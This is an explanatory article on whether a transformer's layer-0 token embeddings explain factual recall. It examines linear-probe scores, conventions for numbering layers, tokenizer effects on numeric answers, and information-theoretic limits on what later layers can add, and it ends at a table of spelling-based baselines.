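# Does the token-embedding lookup explain factual recall? What can be read at layer 0 before a transformer computes anything

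## What is layer 0, and what would it mean for it to explain recall?

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a good one continues with "German" without searching any document, using only the numbers it learned in training. Researchers call this ability factual recall, and for several years they have tried to work out where a model stores a fact and the steps by which the fact reaches the output.

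The first of those steps is a table lookup. The model replaces each piece of the text with a list of numbers that is the same wherever the piece appears. A simple statistical tool can read some facts about a named person or place directly from these lists, before the model has computed anything. Recall might therefore be essentially a lookup, with the rest of the network doing little more than passing the answer along.

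### From prompt to answer

A fact of this kind has three parts, which *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls the subject, the relation and the attribute. Here, the subject is Angela Merkel, the relation is mother tongue and the attribute is German. The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the attribute.

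Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two older models that Geva and colleagues analyzed, the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. Suppose the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" becomes seven tokens, one per word.

Each token has a number that picks out a row of the embedding table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. Training sets the rows along with the rest of the model's parameters, and they don't change afterwards. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the matrix as a learned lookup table from token identities to vectors. The row for Merkel is the same in a sentence about her mother tongue as in an alphabetical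 list of chancellors. Layer 0 consists of the vectors looked up for the prompt's tokens, seven of them for the example prompt. Some models also add a vector for each token's position before any further computation, as the blog post *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* explains. The sum then depends on the token and its position, but not on the surrounding words.

From here on each position carries a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and it is the only part of the model that does. In models of this type it works backwards only: the Merkel position can take in something from Angela, but the Angela position can take in nothing from Merkel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small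 network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the running vector, so that after block ℓ

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the contribution of attention and m(ℓ) that of the MLP. The row from the table, x(0), therefore remains one term of the sum all the way to the top, unless some later block writes its negative and cancels it. After the last block an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

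The final position in the example is "is", and the layer-0 vector for "is" contains no information about Merkel. Elhage and colleagues describe a zero-layer transformer, which has no blocks. It looks up the current token, applies the output matrix and predicts the next token. At best, it reproduces how often one token follows another, so it might predict "Obama" after "Barack". After "is", it would make the same prediction whether the prompt was about Merkel or Pelé. Layer 0 therefore cannot complete the prompt on its own, so attention has to carry information from the name to the end of the prompt. This leaves open whether that information was in the name's embedding row from the start or whether the blocks in between added it, a process that Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment.

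### Reading an attribute out of a vector

The tool for finding out what a vector contains is the linear probe. A researcher collects vectors for many subjects whose attribute is on record, fits a linear map from the vector to the attribute, and scores the map on subjects that played no part in the fitting. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and artworks through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and saved the vector at the last token of each name at layer after layer. They then fitted a ridge regression, which chooses weights W to minimise

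‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the vectors, one per row, and Y the true coordinates or dates. The λ term penalises large weights. It matters because the probe has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for every number it predicts, enough to memorise a good deal.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding probe for facts whose answer is a word. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's vector to the output-matrix row for the answer's first token. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the map's output. To succeed, the map has to send Merkel's vector closer to "German" than to any other token, including tokens that aren't languages.

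They split the data by subject, using 80% of the subjects for training and the other 20% for testing. Otherwise a probe could memorise that a particular vector goes with German. With this split, a right answer for Merkel has to come from something her vector shares with those of other German speakers.

Hits@1 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) are two of the three scores that recur in this literature. Suppose a probe for mother tongue is tested on three people outside its training set, and it ranks the correct language first for Merkel, second for Pelé and fourth for Marie Curie. Hits@1 is the share of items with the correct answer ranked first, here 1/3, or 0.33. MRR is the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank, which gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58. Because MRR gives partial credit for lower ranks, it is never below Hits@1 on the same items, so one study's MRR can't be meaningfully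 compared with another's Hits@1.

Probes that predict years or coordinates are usually scored by R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. If three people died in 1800, 1900 and 2000, and a probe guesses 1820, 1900 and 1960, its squared errors add up to 400 + 0 + 1,600 = 2,000. Guessing the average year, 1900, for all three would give 20,000, so R² is 0.9. A probe that does no better than guessing the average scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

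These numbers mean little without a comparison. Picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives a Hits@1 of 0.00001, which almost any method beats. A fairer comparison is a constant baseline, which gives the same answer for every subject. If the question is what language a person speaks and many of the people on the list are American, answering "English" every time will score quite well.

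### A row for every token, but not for every name

Merkel is a convenient example because the surname is rare and, in the split above, a single token. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, an example from Geva and colleagues, is split into Piet, ro, Men, nea. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), the Eiffel Tower is split into E, iff, el, Tower, and even an ordinary word like "northeastern" becomes four tokens. Such splits are normal. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of the names of places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's lists span more than one token under the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, with a median of three tokens per name.

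Most studies read the subject at its last token. This makes sense at later layers because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the only position in the name that can collect information from all the others. At layer 0, no attention has run, so the vector at that position is just the last token's row in the embedding table, and every name ending in that token has the same vector. The Eiffel Tower and the Willis Tower both end in "Tower", so no probe, linear or not, could use that vector to place one in Paris and the other in Chicago.

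In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) met the same difficulty with 1,500 athletes in a Pythia model. For most of the athletes, the last token of the surname is not enough to tell whether they played baseball, basketball or American football, so the model has to combine the parts of the name before it can look up the sport. But the team grants that the final token's embedding often carries some information about the sport, and this partial signal makes layer 0 worth measuring.

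Shared endings also undermine the subject-disjoint split. Johann Sebastian Bach and his son Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach count as different subjects, so the father may be in the training set and the son in the test set. If "Bach" is a single token, both have the same layer-0 vector at the last position, and the probe gets the son right because it memorised the answer for the father's vector. At the best layer, after the blocks have combined the names, the two vectors can differ.

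Averaging the rows of all the tokens in a name solves part of the problem. The average includes every token but loses their order, so "Duncan" contributes the same thing as a first name and as a surname. Ravfogel and colleagues tried both the last token and the average, but it is unclear which they used for their main results, because they specify the last token in the text and the average in the table caption. They describe the two as comparable in magnitude, which makes the discrepancy less serious. It still matters more at layer 0 than at any other layer, because there the choice determines whether the probe receives a fragment of the name or all of its tokens.

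### Which vector goes by the name "layer 0"?

A model with 32 blocks has 33 vectors per position to probe, one from the embedding table and one after each block. Many researchers extract them with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns the embedding output at index 0 and the vector after each block from index 1 onward, according to the *Transformers documentation*.

Ravfogel and colleagues number their probing results this way, as does Barenholtz. *How Much is Left?* (2026), a study of whether a model's vectors encode how many tokens it still has to write, shows why the convention is useful. A probe on the embedding output did far worse than one on all layers together, so the researchers concluded that the signal was not a property of the current token in isolation.

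People who trace circuits inside models tend to count blocks instead. In the *Fact Finding* posts, layers 0 and 1 are the first two blocks, whose attention combines the pieces of an athlete's name. Another Google DeepMind post measures how much a vector changes "just after layer 0" when the earlier text is cut away. That comparison would be uninformative at the raw embedding, which doesn't depend on earlier text. Ravfogel and colleagues also switch to this usage in one of their proofs, where "Layer 0" is the first attention layer.

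Some sweeps leave out the embedding. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) covers layers 1 to L. Gurnee and Tegmark also began at layer 1, as Barenholtz points out, so the first point on their curves already includes a round of attention and an MLP. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) runs from 0 to L−1 without defining 0. Since L blocks give L+1 vectors, this range omits either the embedding or the last block's output, and a reader cannot tell which. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by stating in parentheses that its sweep includes the embedding layer.

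Being off by one in the layer number matters more here than elsewhere in the network. *Bigram Subnetworks* reports that the first layer often sharply shifts vectors from representing the current token towards predicting the next one. A curve that starts after that shift reveals little about the embedding table.

In Pythia, part of the first block also acts as a lookup. Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each block, on the same input, so the first MLP receives only a token's embedding row. Google DeepMind's team observes that a second lookup table could replace this MLP without changing the model's output. A score taken after the first block therefore reflects both this second lookup and the first attention step, where information moves between tokens. Only the vector from before the first block can be used to measure what the embedding table itself holds.

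### Decodable, sufficient, used

"The fact is in the embedding" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Saying that layer 0 explains recall can mean that the fact is decodable there, meaning that a probe recovers it for new subjects more often than the constant baseline would. This describes the statistics of the vectors. It doesn't show whether the probe has picked up something about Merkel or only that her name looks German. It also doesn't show whether any part of the model reads the fact the same way, because a researcher fitted the probe on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, and the model's own components had no such training.

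A stronger claim is that layer 0 is sufficient: the model could still produce "German" if the token rows for Angela and Merkel were its only information about the subject. Attention would still have to run, for the reason given earlier, and something would have to select the mother tongue from whatever else the rows contain. To test this, one can remove what the blocks add at the subject's positions and leave the rest of the model running. The claim holds if the model still gives the right answer. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the later blocks now receive vectors unlike any in training, and the failure may come from that disruption as well as from missing information.

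The remaining claim is that the model uses the information in the embedding rows. Part of this is trivially true. The name enters the model only through its rows, so replacing Merkel's with Pelé's will change the answer. That shows only that the model depends on which tokens it received. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* finds that a linear classifier recovers token identity with high accuracy in the earliest layers, so a row can serve as a key for a later lookup even if it holds no facts.

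An informative test has to be narrower, changing only the component of the row that the probe reads as "German" to "Portuguese" and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Google DeepMind's team outlines a similar check for its athletes, which would patch the directions that the probe relies on and observe the output, though in vectors from several blocks later. Without such a test, a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this about their own maps of the world, and Barenholtz makes the same point about decoding in general. Ravfogel and colleagues did intervene on the vectors of small transformers that they had trained on synthetic facts, but they describe their evidence for pretrained language models as correlational.

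Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose Merkel's row weakly encodes German because the name often appeared near German words, but the middle blocks retrieve the fact, using the tokens as a key. A probe at layer 0 would succeed, but removing the blocks would ruin the answer, and reversing the weak signal in the row might change nothing. In a slightly different model, the layer-0 signal could add to the retrieved fact and tip a few close calls. That model would use the signal, but the signal would be far from sufficient.

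The lookup explains recall only if the token's embedding row holds enough information to give the answer and the model gets the answer from that row. So far, researchers have mostly measured layer-0 probe scores, which don't directly test either condition.

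## How much can a probe read at layer 0, category by category?

Ravfogel and colleagues measured layer-0 scores for 42 relations in five categories: people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. Averaged over five language models, a linear probe at layer 0 has an MRR between 0.29 and 0.45, depending on the category, compared with 0.44 to 0.69 at the best layer. So a probe can read a fair amount before the model computes anything. But the scores include answers that a probe can guess without knowing the subject, and the scoring method probably makes years and other numbers much easier to get right in some models than in others.

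### The facts and the probe

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the list of facts. In batches of up to 50, it named well-known members of a category and filled in every attribute for each. The researchers prompted it to skip any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute, and they dropped entries with placeholders such as "unknown". They aimed for about 2,000 entities per category and stopped early when a batch added fewer than eight new ones. After filtering, 4,610 entities remained, more than a third of them buildings.

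This procedure favours famous subjects. For people, the attributes included the names of their father, mother and main spouse, although none of these is among the seven relations in the final set. A model can name all three with certainty for only a small minority of people, many of them presumably royalty or modern celebrities. Scores on such a list may not apply to less documented people.

If s is the subject's vector at some layer and D the output-matrix row for the first token of the correct answer, the researchers chose, for each relation, a matrix W and a constant vector b to minimise

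1 − cos(Ws + b, D)

averaged over the training subjects. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so only the direction of the probe's output counts. With squared error, the more usual choice, the researchers had found that the magnitude of the output collapsed. They credit the cosine, along with more data per relation, for a result that earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues had not obtained: a linear map from the subject's vector straight to the output row of the answer.

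The researchers also limited W to rank 512 by building it from two thinner matrices. In a model with 4,096-number vectors, that still leaves about 4.2 million weights. They fitted these weights on at most about 1,330 buildings and, for programming languages, on only about 260 names, leaving about 66 for testing.

The constant vector b lets the probe do reasonably well without using the subject. If W were zero, the probe would output b for every subject, and b could point towards the most common answers. A probe's score therefore includes much of what a constant baseline would get.

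The wording of the prompt can also affect the comparison between layers. The researchers placed each name in a sentence, using one of five templates for a given probe run. Some templates for the century of birth start with the name, but another puts "The century in which" before it. This makes no difference at layer 0. At later layers, the last subject token can attend to "century", and the blocks can start to retrieve that attribute in particular. For relations with such a template, part of the gap between layers may come from the attribute being mentioned before the name.

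### Scores in the five categories

The five models are Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-14B from Alibaba, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Phi-4 from Microsoft. The MRR figures below are averages over all five.

| Category | Entities | Relations | Layer-0 MRR | Best-layer MRR | Layer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Companies | 1,312 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
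| Buildings | 1,662 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Films | 442 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Programming languages | 328 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

People have the largest layer gap and programming languages the smallest, although their layer-0 scores are almost identical. At the best layer, the probe reads facts about people much better than facts about programming languages. So for people, the blocks add a good deal of information that the probe can't find in the embedding rows.

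Films score lowest at both layers. Four of the twelve film relations have a person as the answer (the director, producer, screenwriter or lead actor), with many possible answers. Film titles also help little, because a title like *The Birds* consists of ordinary words whose embedding rows are shared with every other use of those words. For people, five of the seven relations have a short list of likely answers: gender, religion, main language, country of birth and century of birth. The category averages therefore depend on which relations the researchers picked as well as on the kind of subject, so they don't show that embeddings contain more information about people than about films.

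When a relation has few possible answers, as gender does, a predictor can score well while ignoring the subject. If it always ranks the more common gender first and the other second, it scores 1 for everyone of the first gender and 0.5 for everyone else, so its MRR is at least 0.75. If the seven relations count equally, gender then adds about 0.11 to the score for people, a quarter of the 0.44 at layer 0. Ravfogel and colleagues report that their probes' Hits@1 is well above that of a constant baseline, but they don't give the baseline for each category, so the table doesn't show how much of each layer-0 score depends on the subject.

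The paper is inconsistent about whether the probe reads the last subject token or the average over the name's tokens, and this matters here too. The last token of a person's name usually belongs to the surname, which in English gives no hint of gender. The average includes the first name, which often does indicate gender. If the building scores come from the average, 0.37 is what a layer-0 probe can achieve with information from the whole name. If they come from the last token, the probe scores 0.37 from "Tower", "Cathedral" or "Bridge" alone, and one given the whole name might do better.

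### A check on other data

A language model wrote the list of facts, so its errors and biases could have affected the results. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on T-REx, a dataset built without language models that links Wikipedia sentences to facts in the Wikidata knowledge base. They tested three of the five models, both Llamas and Qwen3-14B, on the T-REx relations that matched those in the original list.

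For each model, they kept only the facts it could recall, meaning that the first token of the correct answer was among its top three predictions. This makes high scores more likely than they would be on facts in general, but it suits the question of where recall comes from, which only applies to facts the model can recall.

At the best layer, Hits@1 was between 0.53 and 0.55, three to four times the 0.14 to 0.18 that a predictor would get by always giving the most common answer. This is good evidence that facts are linearly readable somewhere in the model and that the first result wasn't an artefact of Claude's list. It is weaker evidence about layer 0, because the baseline comparison is for the best layer. The researchers describe the layer-0 score on T-REx as non-trivial and report that scores rise from there.

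In all three models, the T-REx scores peak about 75% of the way through the network and dip slightly at the final layer. For the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50–80% of depth, but in their table the last layer is best for 11 of the 25 combinations of model and category. They also report that scores level off after the middle layers, so a tiny difference in score can move the peak by many layers. The discrepancy therefore matters more for claims about where in the network facts become readable than for the size of the layer gap.

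The researchers write that they probed every layer, but the best layers in the main table are all multiples of four, and those on T-REx all fall at quarters of the network's depth. They may have probed only some of the layers. If so, a layer in between could have scored a little higher, which would make the true layer gaps slightly larger than those in the table.

Well before this, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) measured facts layer by layer in *BERTnesia*, using BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks in a text. BERT's own output head works only with the last layer, so they trained a new head for each of the model's 12 layers and had each one complete sentences such as "Nathan Alterman was a ...", where the answer is "poet". The share of right answers grew steadily from layer to layer, with the steepest rise after layer 8. Some facts were easier to read before the last layer. For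 Rocky Balboa's birthplace, Philadelphia ranked first at layer 10 but 26th at the last layer.

Wallat and colleagues read the vector at the blank rather than at the subject's name, and they began after the first block, so this curve doesn't measure what an embedding row holds about a subject. It tracks how the answer reaches the position where the model predicts it. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how readable the answer is at the subject, the only position where layer 0 could contain it.

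### Why do the Qwen models do so well on buildings?

The averages in the table hide a large difference between models. On buildings, both Qwen models score far higher at layer 0 than the other three, averaging about 0.48 against about 0.30. Size can't be the reason, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is the smallest of the five models and Phi-4 has roughly 30 times as many parameters.

A more likely explanation is how the tokenizers split numbers. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) states that Alibaba's team chose to split numbers into single digits. Later Qwen models do the same. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) found that the Qwen tokenizer splits the date 10271606 into its eight digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 splits numbers mostly character by character.

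The other models use longer pieces. Llama-3.1-8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 1931 becomes 193 and 1. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) notes that Phi-4 and several Llama 3 models all have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so Phi-4 probably splits years much as Llama does. Bhatia and colleagues list a Phi model that uses single digits, but it is the older Phi-3.5. Longer pieces make texts shorter, so they take less computation to process, while single digits tend to help with arithmetic, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains.

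A probe only has to predict the answer's first token, so its task is very different under these tokenizers. For the Empire State Building, which opened in 1931, a probe on a Llama model has to distinguish 193 from the tokens for other decades. On a Qwen model, it only has to predict 1, which is also correct for Notre-Dame, the Chrysler Building and every other building finished between 1000 and 1999. Newer buildings need a 2, and a few ancient ones need something else. Because the first token of a year is almost constant in Qwen, a probe can do very well by predicting 1 for every building.

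This is an inference from the tokenizers. Ravfogel and colleagues don't discuss it, but a rough calculation shows that the effect is large enough. If 80% of the buildings date from before 2000, always ranking 1 first and 2 second in a Qwen model gives an MRR of 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. In a Llama model, if the years are spread evenly over 15 decades, the best constant ranking gets only (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15)/15 = 0.22.

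Qwen probes should also have an advantage on height and number of floors. For the Empire State Building's roof height of 381 metres, a Qwen probe only has to predict the 3, whereas a Llama probe has to pick 381 out of hundreds of possible numbers. Together with the two year relations, four of the nine relations are numeric. If all nine count equally, the numeric ones would have to score about 0.4 higher on average in the Qwen models to account for their entire lead, which is quite plausible given the figures for years.

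The other categories allow a simple test, because the Qwen models' lead should be larger where more of the relations are numeric.

| Category | Numeric relations | Qwen lead in layer-0 MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 4 of 9 | 0.18 |
| Companies | 1 of 6 | 0.09 |
| Films | 2 of 12 | 0.08 |
| People | 1 of 7 | 0.02 |
| Programming languages | 1 of 8 | 0.02 |

The categories fit this pattern well. Companies and films have the same share of numeric relations and almost the same lead. For people, the only numeric relation is the century of birth, which has few likely values under any tokenizer, so single-digit tokens help less. For programming languages, the only numeric relation is the year of first appearance. Nearly all of them date from the 1950s or later, so a Llama probe has about eight decades to rank, and a constant ranking does better than for buildings.

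Five categories aren't enough to settle the matter, and the explanation depends on how the researchers handled the space that comes before a year in running text. If a tokenizer makes this space a separate token and the researchers counted it as part of the answer, the first token of every year would be a space in both the Llama and Qwen models, and Qwen's lead would need another explanation. Scores for the individual relations would show whether the original explanation is right. If it is, the Qwen models should be far ahead on completion year and height, and roughly level with the others on architect and location.

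If the inference is right, much of the 0.48 that the Qwen models reach on buildings doesn't come from information about the buildings. The other three models' score of 0.30 is then a better guide to what layer 0 holds, although a constant ranking would also get some of those answers right. A probe that already scores 0.9 on years at layer 0 can't gain much at later layers, so in the Qwen models these relations would make the layer gap look smaller than it is for other facts.

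Words offer similar shortcuts. If "United" is a token, it counts as the right answer for both the United States and the United Kingdom, so the probe doesn't have to tell them apart. For a company's founder or a film's director, the first token usually comes from a first name, so "John" is correct for every John. This applies to all five models and every layer, so it can't explain the Qwen lead. But a hit in these tables only means that the probe got the first token right, which can be much less than the full fact.

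### Do short names explain the small gap for programming languages?

Many programming languages have a single short word for a name, such as Python, Ruby or Rust. When the tokenizer keeps the name whole, no other language has the same vector, so layer 0 avoids the problem it has with the Eiffel Tower and the Willis Tower. The vector also represents the word's other meanings, such as the snake, the gemstone or the corrosion. But the transformer blocks have no pieces to combine, so layer 0 should do well and the later layers should add less.

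One result from Ravfogel and colleagues points this way. They trained their own transformer with one token per word, so most names had several tokens. In a similar experiment with one token per full name, a linear readout recovered more of the attributes, over 97%. They leave the effect of tokenization on pretrained models to future work.

Whole numbers are an extreme case of one-token names, and a single embedding row can hold a number's exact value. Kadlčík and colleagues tried to read the value of each number from 0 to 999 from its row, testing only on numbers they had left out of training. A probe based on sine and cosine waves did better than plain linear regression, recovering almost every value in nearly all of the models, with OLMo 2 32B as the main exception. When they shuffled the rows among the numbers, accuracy fell to zero, so the result depended on information in the rows and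 not on the probe alone.

They also tested whether a model uses this information. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread the rows for 0, 4, 977 and 999. After the researchers adjusted these four rows to fit the general pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it is evidence that the model uses the information, not just that a probe can decode it. Numbers are a favourable case, though, because their values follow a regular order that a model can learn from how people use them. No comparable pattern links the names of programming languages to their designers or licences.

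The scores give only limited support to the short-name explanation. If short names made layer 0 unusually informative, programming languages should score clearly higher there than other categories, but their 0.45 is just 0.01 above the score for people, whose names usually have at least two words. The gap between layer 0 and the best layer is 0.15 smaller for programming languages than for people, and 0.14 of that difference comes from their lower score at the best layer. An explanation therefore mainly has to account for why the later layers do so poorly on programming languages.

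The small sample may be part of the reason, since a probe with only about 260 training examples may miss a pattern that is present in the vectors. Films have the next smallest sample and the next smallest gap. Some of the relations also have one or two dominant answers. For example, most languages have either static or dynamic typing, and many implementations are in C. A constant ranking does well on such relations, and knowing the language adds little. The facts may also be harder, since languages outside the top few dozen appear much less often in ordinary text than famous people do.

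Comparing names of different lengths within the category would separate these explanations. If short names matter, then with the same relations and probe, the layer gap should be smaller for Python and Ruby than for languages whose names the tokenizer splits into several pieces. Ravfogel and colleagues don't report this comparison, and it would be noisy with 66 test names per relation.

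## How should a layer-0 score be compared with a best-layer score?

For facts about people, the probes of Ravfogel and colleagues reach an MRR of 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer. The ratio of these scores, 64%, doesn't measure how much of the model's information about people is present at layer 0. In the standard mathematical sense of information, the blocks can't add any, and a probe would get part of both scores even without information about the person.

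### Why can't later layers hold more information?

Information theory measures how much X reduces uncertainty about Y by their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about Y beforehand, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left after the observer sees X and makes the best possible use of it. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what happens when someone computes with X. For any function f, I(f(X); Y) is at most I(X; Y), so computation can lose information but never create it.

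Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the theorem to probes. After training, every layer is a fixed function of the input, so no layer can contain more information about a property than the input itself. They studied grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, but the argument also applies to facts.

The name Angela Merkel identifies one person, who has one mother tongue, so an observer with unlimited knowledge could determine that language from the name alone. The same observer could determine it from the layer-0 vectors, because they reveal which tokens make up the name. A middle block may well retrieve "German" from its weights, but this adds no mutual information with the answer, because the name already determines it. The block changes how easily a limited reader, such as a linear probe, can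 extract the answer.

The theorem applies to all the vectors in the prompt taken together. A single position, such as "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower, can still gain information through attention. When scores at the last subject token rise across layers, part of the rise may come from attention collecting the rest of the name, and part from the fact becoming easier to read. Averaging the embedding rows of the whole name at layer 0 removes most of the effect of collecting the name.

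The theorem doesn't apply to probe scores, which depend on the probe and its training data as well as on the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech in 11 languages and compared them with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vector also identifies the word, so it can't contain less information than the fixed one. Yet BERT's estimate was lower in six of the languages, because the probes had too little data to find all the information in its vectors.

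### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that fits probing better. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the code. So Xu and colleagues limit the observer to a family V of permitted predictors. The remaining uncertainty is

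H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

where f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the right answer y after seeing x. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with a predictor that sees nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose that 75% of the people in a dataset are men. Without any input, the best prediction is a 75% chance of being a man for every person, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about gender. If the best linear probe at layer 0 reduces this to 0.5 bits, the layer-0 vector holds 0.31 bits of linearly usable information about gender. A later layer can hold more, because decoding a message or inferring a language from a name creates usable information, though no new information in Shannon's sense.

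R² fits this definition. Xu and colleagues show that, for linear predictors with squared error, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the target. R² already subtracts what a constant guess would achieve, whereas Hits@1 and MRR don't.

The choice of probe family V can change the result of a layer comparison. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a non-transformer language model, for parts of speech. With a linear probe, ELMo's first trained layer scored 0.9 percentage points higher than an untrained network on top of the same word embeddings. With a small neural network as the probe, the lead was 0.2 points. Similarly, if linear probes show a gap between layers for facts, a stronger probe might find more at layer 0.

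### What does the later vector add?

Subtracting the layer-0 score from a later layer's score gives the net change, which can be much smaller than the number of new correct answers. Suppose a layer-0 probe is right about 40 of 100 people and a later-layer probe is right about 60, but the later probe misses 15 of the original 40. The scores differ by 20 people, although the later probe is right about 35 people the layer-0 probe got wrong.

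Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what the later vector adds by giving the probe both vectors at once. With B for the baseline vector, here layer 0, and H inside the brackets for the later vector, the quantity is

I(H → Y | B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B, H)

where every term is relative to the same family of probes V. In practice, a researcher trains one probe on the two vectors joined end to end, [B; H], and another on [B; 0], with zeros in place of the later vector. The difference between their scores is what H adds. If the later layer has lost something that B still holds, this no longer counts against it.

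When Hewitt and colleagues scored ELMo's layers separately, the first layer held 0.20 bits more part-of-speech information than the embeddings, and the second held 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to the embeddings, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. So about half the apparent decline between the two layers came from the second layer losing information that the embeddings still had. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 blocks, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part not already in the embeddings lasted much deeper into the network.

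Conditional probing made almost no difference for named entities, where the probe identifies names of people, places and organisations. Of the five properties tested, this is the closest to factual recall. The method might therefore change little for facts too, but it would be worth trying on the final-layer dip that Ravfogel and colleagues found on T-REx. If the dip disappeared, the last block would have dropped information that the name's embedding rows still supply. If it remained, the last block would have made it harder to read facts that earlier blocks had retrieved.

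### How much would a constant answer score?

If 75% of the people in a test set are men, always ranking "male" first and "female" second gives an MRR of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.875 on gender. A probe that scores 0.88 is only 0.005 better than this fixed ranking, which uses no information about the individual person.

The constant baseline for the people category is unknown, so the baselines in this table are hypothetical. The last column is the layer-0 gain over the baseline divided by the best-layer gain.

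| Hypothetical baseline | Gain at layer 0 (0.44) | Gain at the best layer (0.69) | Layer 0's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.69 | 64% |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 49% |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 14% |

The same two scores are thus compatible with layer 0 holding about half of the readable signal or hardly any of it. The layer gap is 0.25 in every row because subtracting one score from the other cancels the baseline. The gap is therefore safer to quote than the ratio, but it doesn't show whether the layer-0 score itself is meaningful.

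The 0.20 baseline looks too low. A fixed ranking scores at least 0.75 on gender. If all seven relations count equally, the other six would have to average 0.11 or less to bring the overall average down to 0.20, yet four of them also have a short list of likely answers. Layer 0's share is therefore probably below half. Scores for individual relations would settle the question.

### Floors and ceilings

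A constant answer is the weakest rival a probe can face. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general yardstick with two reference points. The floor is the highest R² that a predictor can reach from some simple, restricted description of the input, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the highest R² that it can reach from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

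U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the coordinates of places and the dates of people, artworks and headlines. To set the floor, he counted the character n-grams (runs of two to four characters) in each name. "Paris", for example, contains Pa, ar, ri, is, Par, ari, ris, Pari and aris. He trained several kinds of predictor on these counts and kept the one that did best on validation data. The training and test names were the same as in the original study. The probe scores are the published ones for Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, probed 60% of the way through the network.

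| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | Probe R², 7B / 70B | Headroom recovered, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

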